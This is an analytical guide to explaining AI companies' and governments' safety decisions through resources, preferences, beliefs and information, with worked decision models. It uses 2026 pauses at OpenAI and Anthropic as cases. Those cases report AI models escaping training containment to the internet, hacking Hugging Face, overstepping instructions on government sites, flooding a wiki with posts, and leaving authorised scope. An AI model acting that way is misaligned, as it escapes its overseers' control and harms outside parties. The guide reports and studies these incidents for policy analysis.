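# How to explain the safety decisions of AI companies and governments

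## The four factors and the theories built on them

A safety decision is a choice by a company or a government that changes how much risk an AI system may pose, or how much anyone spends to reduce that risk. Many such choices fall to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available, and to the governments with authority over them. Three examples:

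- Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put off pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) from November 2026 to January 2027, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*
- Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, as Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reported.
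- A legislature votes on whether developers must let outsiders test a powerful model before they launch it.

Explaining a safety decision means saying why the actor chose that option over the others it had. Foreign policy scholars have worked on the same kind of problem for decades. They see a large organisation do something important and hear its official reasons, and they have to work out from the outside why it acted. Most of their answers fall under four factors.

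- Resources are what an actor can use: money, computing power, staff, legal authority, and its lead over rivals.
- Preferences are how an actor ranks outcomes, as distinct from the means it picks to reach them.
- Beliefs are what an actor holds to be true or likely, including which means lead to which ends.
- Information is the evidence that reaches an actor, and how evidence is distributed among actors.

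People most often confuse information with belief. Information is the evidence an actor receives, and belief is what the actor concludes from it. Suppose two companies receive the same report of a model trying to break out of its test environment. Managers at one company conclude that the model would do the same in customers' hands, while managers at the other decide that the test was artificial and the behaviour will not recur. Two companies that would interpret any report identically can also act differently because only one of them ran the test. An analyst who suspects that information was the cause would look for records of who received which report and when, while one who suspects belief would look for records of how people interpreted a report they all had.

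In *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997), the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik uses "preference" only for a ranking of underlying outcomes, as distinct from strategies, tactics and policies. This differs from everyday speech, in which a company can "prefer" delay. On Moravcsik's definition delay is a strategy, and a company can switch to it from release without changing how it ranks profits, accidents and its standing in the industry. He therefore objects to the phrase "country A changed its preferences in response to an action by country B", because country B's action can change only country A's strategy.

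### Which theory stresses which factor

Moravcsik sorts theories of international relations by the factor they use to explain what states do. In a later primer, *Liberal Theories of International Relations* (2022), he distinguishes four families. Realists explain state behavior by the distribution of coercive power resources. Institutionalists explain it by the distribution of information, which international institutions can improve. Most non-rational theories explain it by beliefs about which means lead to which ends. Liberals start from what states want. "Liberal" here refers to theories in which social groups shape a government's aims through identities, economic interests or the way institutions represent people. The term has no connection with left-wing parties or with a forecast of cooperation.

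Moravcsik illustrates the four theories mainly with war. Realists look for an imbalance of power between the two sides. Institutionalists look for a bargain that failed because one side had private information or because both were uncertain. Non-rational theorists look at the beliefs and propensities of leaders or bureaucracies. Liberals ask whether some state had aims so extreme that others would not submit to them. Moravcsik also applies the theories to trade protection. Economists widely agree that free trade raises a country's total welfare, yet governments often restrict it. Liberals attribute this mostly to pressure from producers who cannot compete abroad. Realists cite the wish for self-sufficiency in a dangerous world, institutionalists cite the lack of institutions to manage a deal, and non-rational theorists cite an attachment to mercantilist doctrine.

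The names of the families are a poor guide to the factor a scholar actually uses. Legro and Moravcsik (1999), in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, examined work by self-described realists and argued that much of it explained events mainly by preferences, beliefs or institutions rather than material power. They proposed to limit realism to three assumptions: rational, unitary actors with no authority above them; goals that conflict; and bargaining outcomes that follow material resources. They conceded that few if any realists had put it in exactly those terms, and thanked several of the criticised scholars for "detailed corrections and rebuttals". The sorting is therefore one side's view of a disputed field, but it is still useful because it focuses on the cause in an explanation rather than the author's school. Legro and Moravcsik also call the family built on beliefs "epistemic", which is a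 better name than "non-rational" because an actor can reason well from a belief that nobody else shares.

Moravcsik uses the sorting to argue that analysts should begin with preferences, because claims about power already depend on assumptions about what each side wants. Following the political scientist Robert Dahl, he points out that we need to know what B would otherwise have done to tell whether A induced B to act. Claims about information also depend on preferences, since a lack of information can explain a failed negotiation only if both sides wanted a deal. He therefore proposes first establishing what each state wants, then asking how power and information shaped the bargaining. He also cites cases, including Vietnam, in which the weaker side prevailed because it cared more about the issue.

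Realists such as Kenneth Waltz, whom Moravcsik quotes, raise the serious objection that results in world politics seldom match anyone's intentions, so studying intentions yields no valid generalisations. On this view, states settle for second- and third-best strategies, and their conduct is determined by "what they can get or what they know".

These factors and theories concern states, so applying them to companies is an extension. The list of factors carries over fairly well, but the predictions of each theory may not. Realists and liberals both assume anarchy, meaning that no government stands above the actors, whereas companies are subject to courts and regulators. In realist theory, resources let one state threaten or bribe another. For a company deciding whether to hold back a model, money and a technical lead matter largely because they reduce how much it loses by waiting.

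### Release or delay: a worked example

Take a company with a finished model and two options. Releasing it now earns 100, in whatever unit the company counts. There is a probability *p* of 4% that the model causes a serious accident, which would cost the company 1,000. Delaying for more safety work earns only 70, because some customers go to rivals, but it halves *p*. The expected value of each option is its earnings minus the probability of an accident times its cost:

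- Release: 100 − (0.04 × 1,000) = 60
- Delay: 70 − (0.02 × 1,000) = 50

The company releases. Each row below the first changes one thing and leaves the rest of the example as it was.

| What is different | Factor | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 60 | 50 |
| Delay earns 85 | Resources | 60 | 65 |
| An accident weighs 2,000 | Preferences | 20 | 30 |
| The company believes *p* is 8% | Beliefs | 20 | 30 |
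| A test comes back bad, and *p* is 11% | Information | −10 | 15 |

Each of the four changes reverses the choice. In the resources row, the company is richer and can keep most of its customers while they wait. In the preferences row, it faces the same accident with the same probability, but its leaders give more weight to the harm, perhaps because they count damage to outsiders that the company would never have to pay for. In the beliefs row, the company's staff have re-examined the same evidence and reached a more pessimistic conclusion.

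In the information row, the company thinks before the test that there is a 70% chance that the model is fairly safe, with *p* at 1%, and a 30% chance that it is dangerous, with *p* at 11%. The average is (0.7 × 1%) + (0.3 × 11%) = 4%, the same as in the original example, so a company that didn't run the test would release the model. Releasing is still the better choice after a good result, by 90 to 65, but after a bad result a different choice is better, with a value of 15. Running the test before choosing is therefore worth (0.7 × 90) + (0.3 × 15) = 67.5 on average, against 60 for releasing untested, so the company should be willing to pay up to 7.5 for the test. Two companies with the same initial belief can make opposite decisions if only one of them buys the test.

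We can also work out how much would have to change for the company to choose delay. Delay gives up 30 in earnings and halves the expected accident loss (*p* times the cost of an accident), so it is the better choice when that loss exceeds 60. In the original example the loss is 40. With everything else fixed, the company would delay if *p* rose above 6%, the cost of an accident rose above 1,500, or the earnings from delay rose above 80. It would also delay, with every other number unchanged, if it believed that the extra safety work would remove more than three-quarters of the risk instead of half. Of these changes, this last one is the closest to Moravcsik's phrase about means and ends.

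The rows for preferences and beliefs have identical values because only the product of probability and cost enters the calculation. Doubling one has the same effect as doubling the other, so an observer cannot tell which doubled from any number of the company's choices between these two options, but a staff forecast that put *p* at 8% would show that it was the probability. More generally, an observer who sees only that the company delayed cannot tell which of the four factors changed, or whether several changed a little.

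The example also shows the limit of Moravcsik's case for preferences. An analyst has to start with preferences, because no row can be filled in without knowing how much an accident matters to the company. But in three of the four reversals that figure stays at 1,000, so something other than preferences causes the change.

Press accounts of Anthropic's postponement bear on all four factors. Mint reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called six weeks significant in an industry whose leading US companies are often only a few months apart. This concerns resources, because it describes what the company gives up by waiting. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quoted his aim of holding the company to a "higher standard of safety", which sounds like a preference, though it could equally describe a new strategy for pursuing an old preference.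 His worry that AI systems which help build their successors could outpace human oversight is a belief. As for information, Mint noted that the delay followed a projection by METR, an independent research group, that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay. If so, other kinds of evidence could still have contributed to it. Most of this comes from Amodei, who announced the decision and had reason to present it well, and none of it shows which factor was decisive.

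### The unitary rational actor

The worked example assumes that the company has one value of *p* and one figure for the cost of an accident. Graham Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, described the same kind of assumption about states. An analyst who treats a nation as a unitary rational actor gives it one set of goals, one set of perceived alternatives, and a single estimate of the consequences of each alternative. The nation then picks the alternative whose consequences rank highest by its goals. Allison noted that this model is analogous to the rational entrepreneur in economists' theory of the firm, so economists were already using a similar model for companies.

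For Moravcsik, rational actors need only be broadly purposive; they need not calculate perfectly or have all the relevant information. Legro and Moravcsik also allow for miscalculation, provided that the errors are random. If an actor errs repeatedly in the same direction, something other than rationality has to explain the errors, such as the actor's beliefs.

Analysts begin with this assumption partly because it makes a government's response to a crisis easier to reason about. The response consists of thousands of acts by thousands of people, and the assumption lets analysts treat them as one choice by "the United States". Allison, who later criticised the habit, called it "a productive shorthand". The assumption also gives analysts a method. They ask which goal would have made an act the nation's best available choice, then check the candidate goals against the details. Allison's example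 is a study by Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush of why the Soviet Union placed missiles in Cuba in 1962. Horelick and Rush rejected the explanation that Moscow wanted to probe American intentions, because the Soviets were installing intermediate-range missiles as well as medium-range ones, and the intermediate-range missiles were more expensive and more visible than a probe would have needed.

The method needs that check against details because an analyst can otherwise find a goal to fit almost any act, and the table above shows how little the act alone establishes. But the assumption does yield predictions. Allison derives, for example, that an actor becomes less likely to choose an option when its disadvantages increase. By this reasoning, a law that made developers pay more for accidents should produce more delays, and researchers could check whether it did.

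The shorthand can work even when people within a company or state disagree. Moravcsik cites formal research that identified conditions under which a divided state behaves as if it were unitary and rational. Where those conditions fail, the shorthand is misleading. Suppose the safety staff in the worked example put *p* at 8% and the sales staff put it at 4%. The company then has no single *p*. It should delay according to the first estimate but release according to the second, so what it does depends on whose estimate counts.

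Allison's general complaint was that government policy is really made by "a conglomerate of large organizations and political actors", and he offered two alternative models. In one, an action is the output of large organisations following established routines. In the other, it is the result of bargaining among officials with different goals and unequal power.

The three models have been very influential, but Bendor and Hammond (1992) analysed the internal logic of each in *Rethinking Allison's Models* and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. An analyst can still use the models by first treating the company or government as a single actor, then looking inside it if the details of what it did fit no single goal.

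## Establishing what was decided, when and by whom

Before testing any of the four factors, an analyst has to know exactly which decision needs explaining. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped or postponed several kinds of work on safety grounds. News reports called many of these "pauses", but they differed in scope, length and stated reason, and at least one had ended before the public heard of it.

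A full description of a decision has five parts:

- what the actor did
- when it did so
- which alternative it rejected
- which person or body had the authority to choose
- what carried on unchanged

A description of OpenAI's halt of September 2026, which followed a model's escape from a training environment that was supposed to be offline, might read: "Between 20 and 25 September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools, rather than stopping only the training run in which the escape happened. The halt did not cover its weaker models. The company wrote that 'we' decided, without naming anyone."

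### Why one option rather than another

"Why did OpenAI halt training in September?" has too many true answers. The company had a model that was able to escape, it could tolerate a delay, a monitoring system raised an alert, and staff presumably feared a worse escape. An analyst can't tell from the question which of these to include.

The question "Why did OpenAI halt work on all of its most capable models rather than only the affected run?" is easier to answer, because we can ignore anything that favours both options equally. Suppose an investor in the earlier release-or-delay example gives the company 20 whether it releases or delays. The value of releasing rises from 60 to 80 and the value of delaying from 50 to 70, so the company still releases. The gift cannot explain that choice, because releasing is worth 10 more than delaying with or without it.

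In the September case, there is direct evidence about the rejected alternative because OpenAI tried it first. The news article *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes the company's incident report, in which OpenAI wrote that it stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause the rest. OpenAI also wrote that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. A plausible explanation for pausing all the runs is that, if the others depended on the same network restrictions, stopping only one would have left them exposed.

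The answer also depends on which alternative we have in mind. Suppose we ask why OpenAI stopped the runs rather than letting them continue under closer watch. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a human acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Closer watch would not have been much reassurance, because noticing the problem had not been enough to stop the run quickly. An analyst who cites the network gap and one who cites the failed shutdown may seem to disagree, but they are answering different questions.

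The actor must also have been able to choose the alternative. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models might have crossed into a risk category in which OpenAI's own policies required it to pause their development. If the experts were right, continuing would have broken the policy, so an analyst should ask why OpenAI complied, or why it chose one form of pause over another. The best evidence that an option was available is that the actor had used it before, its staff wrote it down as a possibility, or a rival in a similar position took it.

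### The pauses of July to September 2026

OpenAI described its summer measures mainly in two posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026). Astra was OpenAI's next flagship model. Several measures concerned reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Others concerned inference, which means running an existing model.

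On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed its two halts in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had been shelved.

| What stopped | What continued | Duration | Stated reason | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research inference that could run code or use internet tools | Workloads that staff cleared one by one | From just after the July incident; varied by workload | The Hugging Face incident | OpenAI, 18 August |
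| OpenAI: RL on its latest models intended for deployment | Some research work under new controls | Two weeks | Time to secure research environments and extend monitoring | OpenAI, 18 August |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Until 28 August | Need for more evidence of alignment and of working safeguards | OpenAI, 18 August |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Work on weaker models; security testing | Until 1 October | A gap in network restrictions | OpenAI, 25 September |
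| OpenAI: October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear | Open-ended | In tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Wall Street Journal, 28 September |
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations | Unclear | Unclear | Alignment and security | Anthropic, 31 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Lower-risk environments, by implication | Several weeks | Alignment and security | Anthropic, 31 August |

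The adjectives and verbs in these descriptions matter. A company that stops "external" evaluations may still run internal ones, and a company that pauses "higher-risk" environments can still train in all the others. The headline of the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) suggests a cancellation, whereas "shelves", in a Reuters headline about GPT-6.1 Astra, leaves open a later release. In August OpenAI described its largest run as "planned" and "on hold", but in September it wrote that it had "restarted" the run, which suggests the run had already begun before the hold. Interrupting a run could waste computing time that postponing one would not, so an analyst estimating what the company lost through the hold would need to find out which happened.

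The September halt ended on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. For about three weeks, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the halt was still in force. The company had set two conditions for ending it: confirming that the gap was closed, and further red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account of the red-teaming, in which teams of AI agents attacked the research environments and found unknown flaws in open-source software and misconfigured services that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions, then resumed RL training and internal inference. This account is consistent with the conditions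 OpenAI had set, though the company itself judged whether it had met them. The training run that caused the trouble did not resume, and according to TechSpot, OpenAI planned a fresh run instead.

OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days. Counting back from 1 October puts its start on 20 September, the day of the escape. But OpenAI stopped the affected run before it began the wider pause, so the pause may have started later. It had begun by 25 September, when OpenAI announced it, so it lasted between six and 11 days.

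It is harder to establish who had the authority. Both summer posts list OpenAI as the author, and neither identifies a decision-maker. In July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review of the Hugging Face incident, but overseeing a review does not imply the power to stop a training run. The August post says that the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that an urgent alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. Under that rule, staff on duty could stop a single run, but a halt to all work on the most capable models probably needed someone more senior, a difference that is lost if both are described as decisions by "OpenAI".

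### Ranking the evidence

Sources for a decision differ in how close they are to the choice and in how much their authors lose by shading the truth. For finding out why an actor chose as it did, a reasonable order from strongest to weakest is:

1. Internal documents from the time, such as minutes, emails and test logs. The people who wrote them did not yet know how things would turn out, so these are the best evidence of which options staff considered and what they expected. But careful employees write with lawyers in mind, and some of the most important conversations leave no record. Leaked documents are also a selection, and whoever leaked them did the selecting.
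2. Sworn testimony. Witnesses face penalties for lying, and a questioner can ask directly about the rejected alternative. Memories fade, though, and lawyers prepare witnesses. The Hugging Face incident led to a Senate investigation, which could produce testimony about the pauses.
3. Regulatory and stock-market filings. Companies can be liable for false statements in them, which makes them good for dates, costs and formal powers. Their lists of risks are much less useful, because lawyers include every danger they can think of. The appearance of a risk on the list does not show that any manager worried about it.
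4. Official reports, including a company's account of its own incident. These often have precise times and technical detail. The company usually decides what to cover, and outsiders may be unable to check it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.
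5. Press reports from unnamed sources. They can reveal disagreements that a company would never publish, but readers cannot judge the source's motives or how close the source was to events. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) relied on "a source familiar" for the claim that the Hugging Face incident had changed thinking across the labs. Even a named source may be remote. In the same article Dan Shipper, who runs a different company, described concern among researchers because the problem was "apparently" more widespread than they had thought.
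6. Later public explanations. These establish the official reason and sometimes the act itself. Their authors know by then how the decision turned out and which reason sounds best.

The reasons OpenAI gave in August for slowing its training show why public explanations come last. Its post cited the Hugging Face incident and, separately, early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the slowdown to an unreleased model's escape. But the newsletter thezvi quotes Heath as saying that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told him the reason was that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", and its author suspected that this was the main cause. All of these reasons may have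 contributed. But tighter security could in principle satisfy a company worried about capability, while one worried about misalignment would also want to change the model, so an analyst would want to know how much each reason mattered.

The ranking of sources depends on the question. A news story published that day can be better evidence of when something happened than testimony given two years later. Admissions that embarrass the speaker also deserve more trust than their rank suggests. A company has little reason to invent a failed shutdown, though it has strong reason to describe its own motives favorably. Most of the public evidence about the 2026 pauses comes from the bottom three ranks. That evidence is fairly good for establishing what stopped and when, but much weaker for establishing why.

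### Common errors

One error is to mistake the reason a decision was announced for the reason it was made. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites, and within hours it announced the pause in training. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press story, placed the decision to pause just after that disclosure, so a reader would naturally assume that the government-site incidents caused it. But OpenAI's incident report attributes the pause to the escape on 20 September, and its count of 11 days implies that the pause began the same day. The bad publicity may explain why OpenAI announced the pause that Friday, but not why it stopped work.

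Accounts can also merge separate decisions into one. Forkast, a news site, combined the hold on the largest run with the two-week stop, called them a decision "triggered by an internal risk threshold", and wrote that the pause followed a finding about Astra on 7 August. But OpenAI was already describing the two-week stop in the past tense on 18 August, so the stop must have begun by 4 August, three days before the finding. Earlier signs of Astra's abilities could have contributed to the stop, but the finding could not. The finding may have contributed to the hold on the largest run, which has no published start date. OpenAI did link the 7 August finding to a different measure, a new monitoring requirement whenever Astra ran with tools. The same day, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported another decision, a delay to the model's release.

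A decision to carry on is as much a safety decision as a decision to stop, though dramatic decisions attract the most study. OpenAI changed how much risk it accepted when it restarted the largest run on 28 August, and also when it required extra monitoring. It estimated that this monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing cost of the inference it monitored. Studying only pauses cannot show what causes them, because the supposed causes may have been present as often when companies carried on. To find out whether escapes lead to halts, we would need to include escapes that were not followed by a halt.

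Companies have a good deal of control over which of those cases the public sees. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki. Fortune (2026) noted in September that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The company then disclosed six more incidents and began a new reporting process, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). An analyst who compared incident counts from before and after that change could mistake better reporting for an increase in incidents.

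Hindsight causes errors even when every fact is correct. OpenAI's agents found flaws during the September halt that would have been a good reason for it, but OpenAI couldn't have halted because of flaws it hadn't yet found. On 7 August, OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might meet the Critical threshold, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra did. An explanation of a choice made in early August has to rely on the earlier conclusion. One way to avoid these errors is to record when each piece of evidence reached the people who decided, and to set aside anything that reached them after the choice.

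## Measuring the resources that limited the choice

Once an analyst knows which option the actor chose and which it rejected, resources are usually the easiest factor to examine, because money, chips and staff leave more records than motives do. It is harder to work out which resources affected the choice, since a company can have plenty of something that made no difference to its decision.

For a company, four resources matter most:

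- Cash and revenue. The most useful figure is how many months the company could keep operating on the money it has. Press reports more often give annualised revenue, which multiplies a recent month by 12. A company that took in $1 billion in June and $2 billion in September could truthfully report either $12 billion or $24 billion, and neither figure shows how much it spent.
- Computing power. An analyst needs the total, and also how the company divides it between customers, research and safety. Outsiders seldom know the division. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that a company at full speed puts 50% of its computing power into making models more capable and 5% into safety, which leaves 45% for customers. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario and not as estimates for any real company.
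- Safety staff. Headcounts are hard to compare because one company may include its security engineers and another may not. It is more informative to ask how many people can test a model or stop a training run.
- Lead over rivals. This is the time a rival would need to reach the same capability. Amodei's remark that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart is a rough guide from an interested party. Comparing released models can also mislead, because a rival may have finished a better model that it has not launched.

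A government's equivalent resources are expert staff who can check a company's claims, legal powers to demand information or block a release, and control over chips and energy through export licences and data centre permits.

US federal powers over AI companies were limited in 2026. Ferguson (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* in June that the only constraints on the AI races were financial and physical, and that the federal government had resisted state initiatives and left the matter to Congress. On 29 September, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and does not address how fast the companies develop AI. A government that opposed regulation would have chosen a voluntary accord even with full legal powers, so the accord doesn't show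 that Washington lacked the power to impose a binding one.

### Would more or less have changed the choice?

A resource helps to explain a decision only if the actor would have chosen differently with more or less of it. The investor's gift in the earlier release-or-delay example would not have changed the company's decision. Extra cash matters if it reduces the losses from waiting, for example by paying for discounts that keep customers loyal, or if the company would otherwise run out. Without new income, a company with three months of cash cannot survive a four-month delay. Five months of cash would be enough, and 50 would make no further difference to whether it survives.

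The same test applies to a lead. A six-week delay uses 46% of a three-month lead (6 of about 13 weeks) and 11.5% of a one-year lead (6 of 52 weeks). A company might accept the delay if it had a one-year lead and reject it if it had a three-month lead, even with the same cash and the same fear of accidents.

These percentages assume that rivals continue at the same pace, and they are only as accurate as the estimate of the lead. If outsiders can only estimate that a company is two to six months ahead, a six-week delay uses between 23% and 69% of its lead.

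Computing power complicates the calculation because companies keep installing chips while they wait. Gan assumes that a company's total computing power doubles every six months, so it would have about 17% more after six weeks. Gan models the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, if a company halves the share of its computing power that goes to research, from 50% to 25%, that period lengthens from 18 months to 22.1, an increase of less than a quarter. This result also assumes that quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace of progress. Rivals are installing chips too, so a company that slows down alone still loses some of its lead.

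An analyst cannot rerun the decision with a different lead, but can look for a similar choice that the company faced when its lead was larger, or the same choice faced by a rival with more cash. Planning documents are better evidence. If Anthropic's staff had assessed a six-month postponement and rejected it because a rival would overtake them, that would show that the lead limited the length of the delay, but not that it explained why Anthropic delayed at all.

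### Relative position, suppliers and spare resources

Realists explain what states do by their power relative to other states. Suppose a joint pause would set the leading state back 10 units and its rival 2. The leader might refuse even if the pause reduced its expected losses from accidents by more than 10 units, because the pause would narrow the gap between them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that fear of falling behind could also push officials to tolerate a risk of more than 10% of losing control of AI.

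Relative position matters more when a lead lasts longer. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. AGI means systems that perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. A RAND report on AGI and economic dominance describes the view that early advantages tend to erode because rivals can invest, imitate and reallocate resources. An official who held that view would have less reason to race than one who expected the same lead to last. An analyst should therefore record both how large the actor's lead was and how long the actor expected it to last, even though the expectation is a belief and not a resource.

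Gan's model roughly estimates how much competition for first place could matter among companies. Three competing companies complete the period described above in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule. Gan attributes the resulting difference in catastrophe risk to two causes: companies compete for a prize, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. Competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference if the risk at full speed is 75%, and 44% if that risk is 25%. These shares are averages, because the result depends on which cause Gan removes first. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies in the model would choose to put half their computing power into research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce that choice, and is not independent evidence that real companies race for this reason.

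Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik's theory of resource dependence, set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), holds that outsiders who control resources an organisation needs gain influence over it. The outsiders' influence is greater when the resource is important, when they can decide who receives it and how, and when there are few other suppliers. A company that gets 80% of its computing power from one supplier is more exposed than one that gets 20% from each of five, even if both have the same total.

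A large investment doesn't show that the investor influenced a particular safety decision. An analyst would want evidence that the supplier wanted something, that the company knew it, and that the company would have decided differently if it could easily have replaced the supplier. Microsoft's influence as a supplier became visible during OpenAI's 2023 board crisis. A company's dependence can also change while its total resources stay the same. For example, a share listing such as Anthropic's gives a new group of investors some influence.

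*A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (Cyert and March, 1963) describes organisational slack, the resources an organisation has beyond the minimum it needs to keep employees, investors and other necessary participants from leaving. Slack lets managers fund goals that are not necessary for the organisation's survival. If a company takes in 100 and has to spend 95 to keep everyone it needs, it can spend up to 5 on safety research that nobody outside demands. A 5% fall in revenue would eliminate all of that money.

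The theory predicts that companies will expand such research in good years and that it will be among the first things they cut in bad ones. It makes no such prediction about safety work that customers or the law require, because the company needs that work to operate. Testing the theory therefore requires separate figures for the two kinds of spending, which company accounts may not provide. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, which is a reason to expect pressure on voluntary spending.

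The source of the resources for safety also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a company that can take computing power for safety either from its customers or from research on more capable models. If the power comes from customers, the best safety budget is 11.5% of the total. At that point, taking a little more from research would reduce the danger by 22% to 28% more than taking it from customers, because cutting research slows the company as well as freeing computing power for safety. But the company may find it harder to cut research if it fears losing its lead. These results depend on the same kind of assumed catastrophe risk as Gan's.

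### When more resources make a race more dangerous

Cyert and March's theory might lead us to expect richer companies to be safer. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that this depends on how many companies are competing. Their argument has four steps:

1. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first. Safety lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe but slows arrival.
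2. Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the pool towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous when it does.
3. There is a critical number of firms. Below it, firms expect to gain from AGI. Above it, they race even though AGI has negative expected value for them.
4. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk changes sign at the critical number.

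According to an article by UChicago Harris (2026), where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms.

A small invented example, which is not taken from their paper, produces the same pattern. The first firm to build AGI gains 100 if all goes well. If there is a catastrophe, every firm loses 100. The risk of catastrophe equals *f*, the share of its resources that the winner spent on speed. There are *N* identical firms, so each has one chance in *N* of winning, and the value of AGI to a firm when it arrives is:

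100(1 − *f*)/*N* − 100*f*

The firms discount future gains and losses at 10% a year. Let *U* be the value of AGI after this discount for waiting. A firm that moves slightly more of its resources to speed gets a better chance of a win, which is worth 100(1 − *f*) − 100*f*, or 100 − 200*f*. But its wins also become riskier, which costs it 200*f*, and winning ends the race, so it gives up *U*. The firm has no reason to move more resources in either direction when these balance:

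100 − 400*f* = *U*

With three firms, the balance is at *f* = 25%, where AGI is worth 75/3 − 25 = 0 to each firm and 100 − 400*f* is also zero. *U* is positive with two firms, so *f* is below 25%, and negative with six, so *f* is above 25%. More resources shorten the wait, so the firms discount *U* less and it moves further from zero. This lowers *f* with two firms and raises it with six.

In the table, a firm's annual rate of reaching AGI is proportional to what it spends on speed. A firm with one unit of resources would have a 20% annual rate if it spent everything on speed.

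| Firms | Units per firm | Risk of catastrophe (*f*) | Average wait for AGI | Value of AGI to each firm on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 23.2% | 10.8 years | 15 |
| 2 | 3 | 21.9% | 3.8 years | 17 |
| 3 | 1 | 25.0% | 6.7 years | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 25.0% | 2.2 years | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 28.1% | 3.0 years | −16 |
| 6 | 3 | 28.9% | 1.0 years | −17 |

Tripling each firm's resources makes AGI arrive sooner in every case, but it reduces the risk when there are two firms and increases it when there are six. Dividing six units of resources equally among six firms instead of two raises the risk from 21.9% to 28.1%.

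The six firms keep racing because a firm that left would lose its chance of winning and still face the danger from the other five. With one unit each, and after discounting, staying in the race is worth −12 and leaving is worth −21. Dziuda gives the same explanation in the UChicago Harris article, saying that a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they take part, so they may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and treats the catastrophe as a loss that cancels out of the comparison between racing and waiting, because it affects everyone. The loss does not fully cancel out in the example above, where a firm can make its own victory safer.

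An analyst therefore can't assume that becoming richer made a company more cautious. Counting its rivals isn't enough either, because the critical number depends on how much the firms value winning and fear a catastrophe. In the example, doubling the prize to 200 raises the critical number from three to four. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can also slow firms down, because a firm may delay to learn from its rivals' experiments. A delay is therefore not good evidence that a company had resources to spare.

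### Chip export controls

Control over chips is one of the US government's strongest resources in AI policy. In October 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and it generally refused them. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip from the generation before its newest, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026, the department began reviewing H200 licence applications case by case and limited shipments to China to half the amount sold to US customers. At that limit, China would receive one-third of the H200 computing power sold in the two countries.

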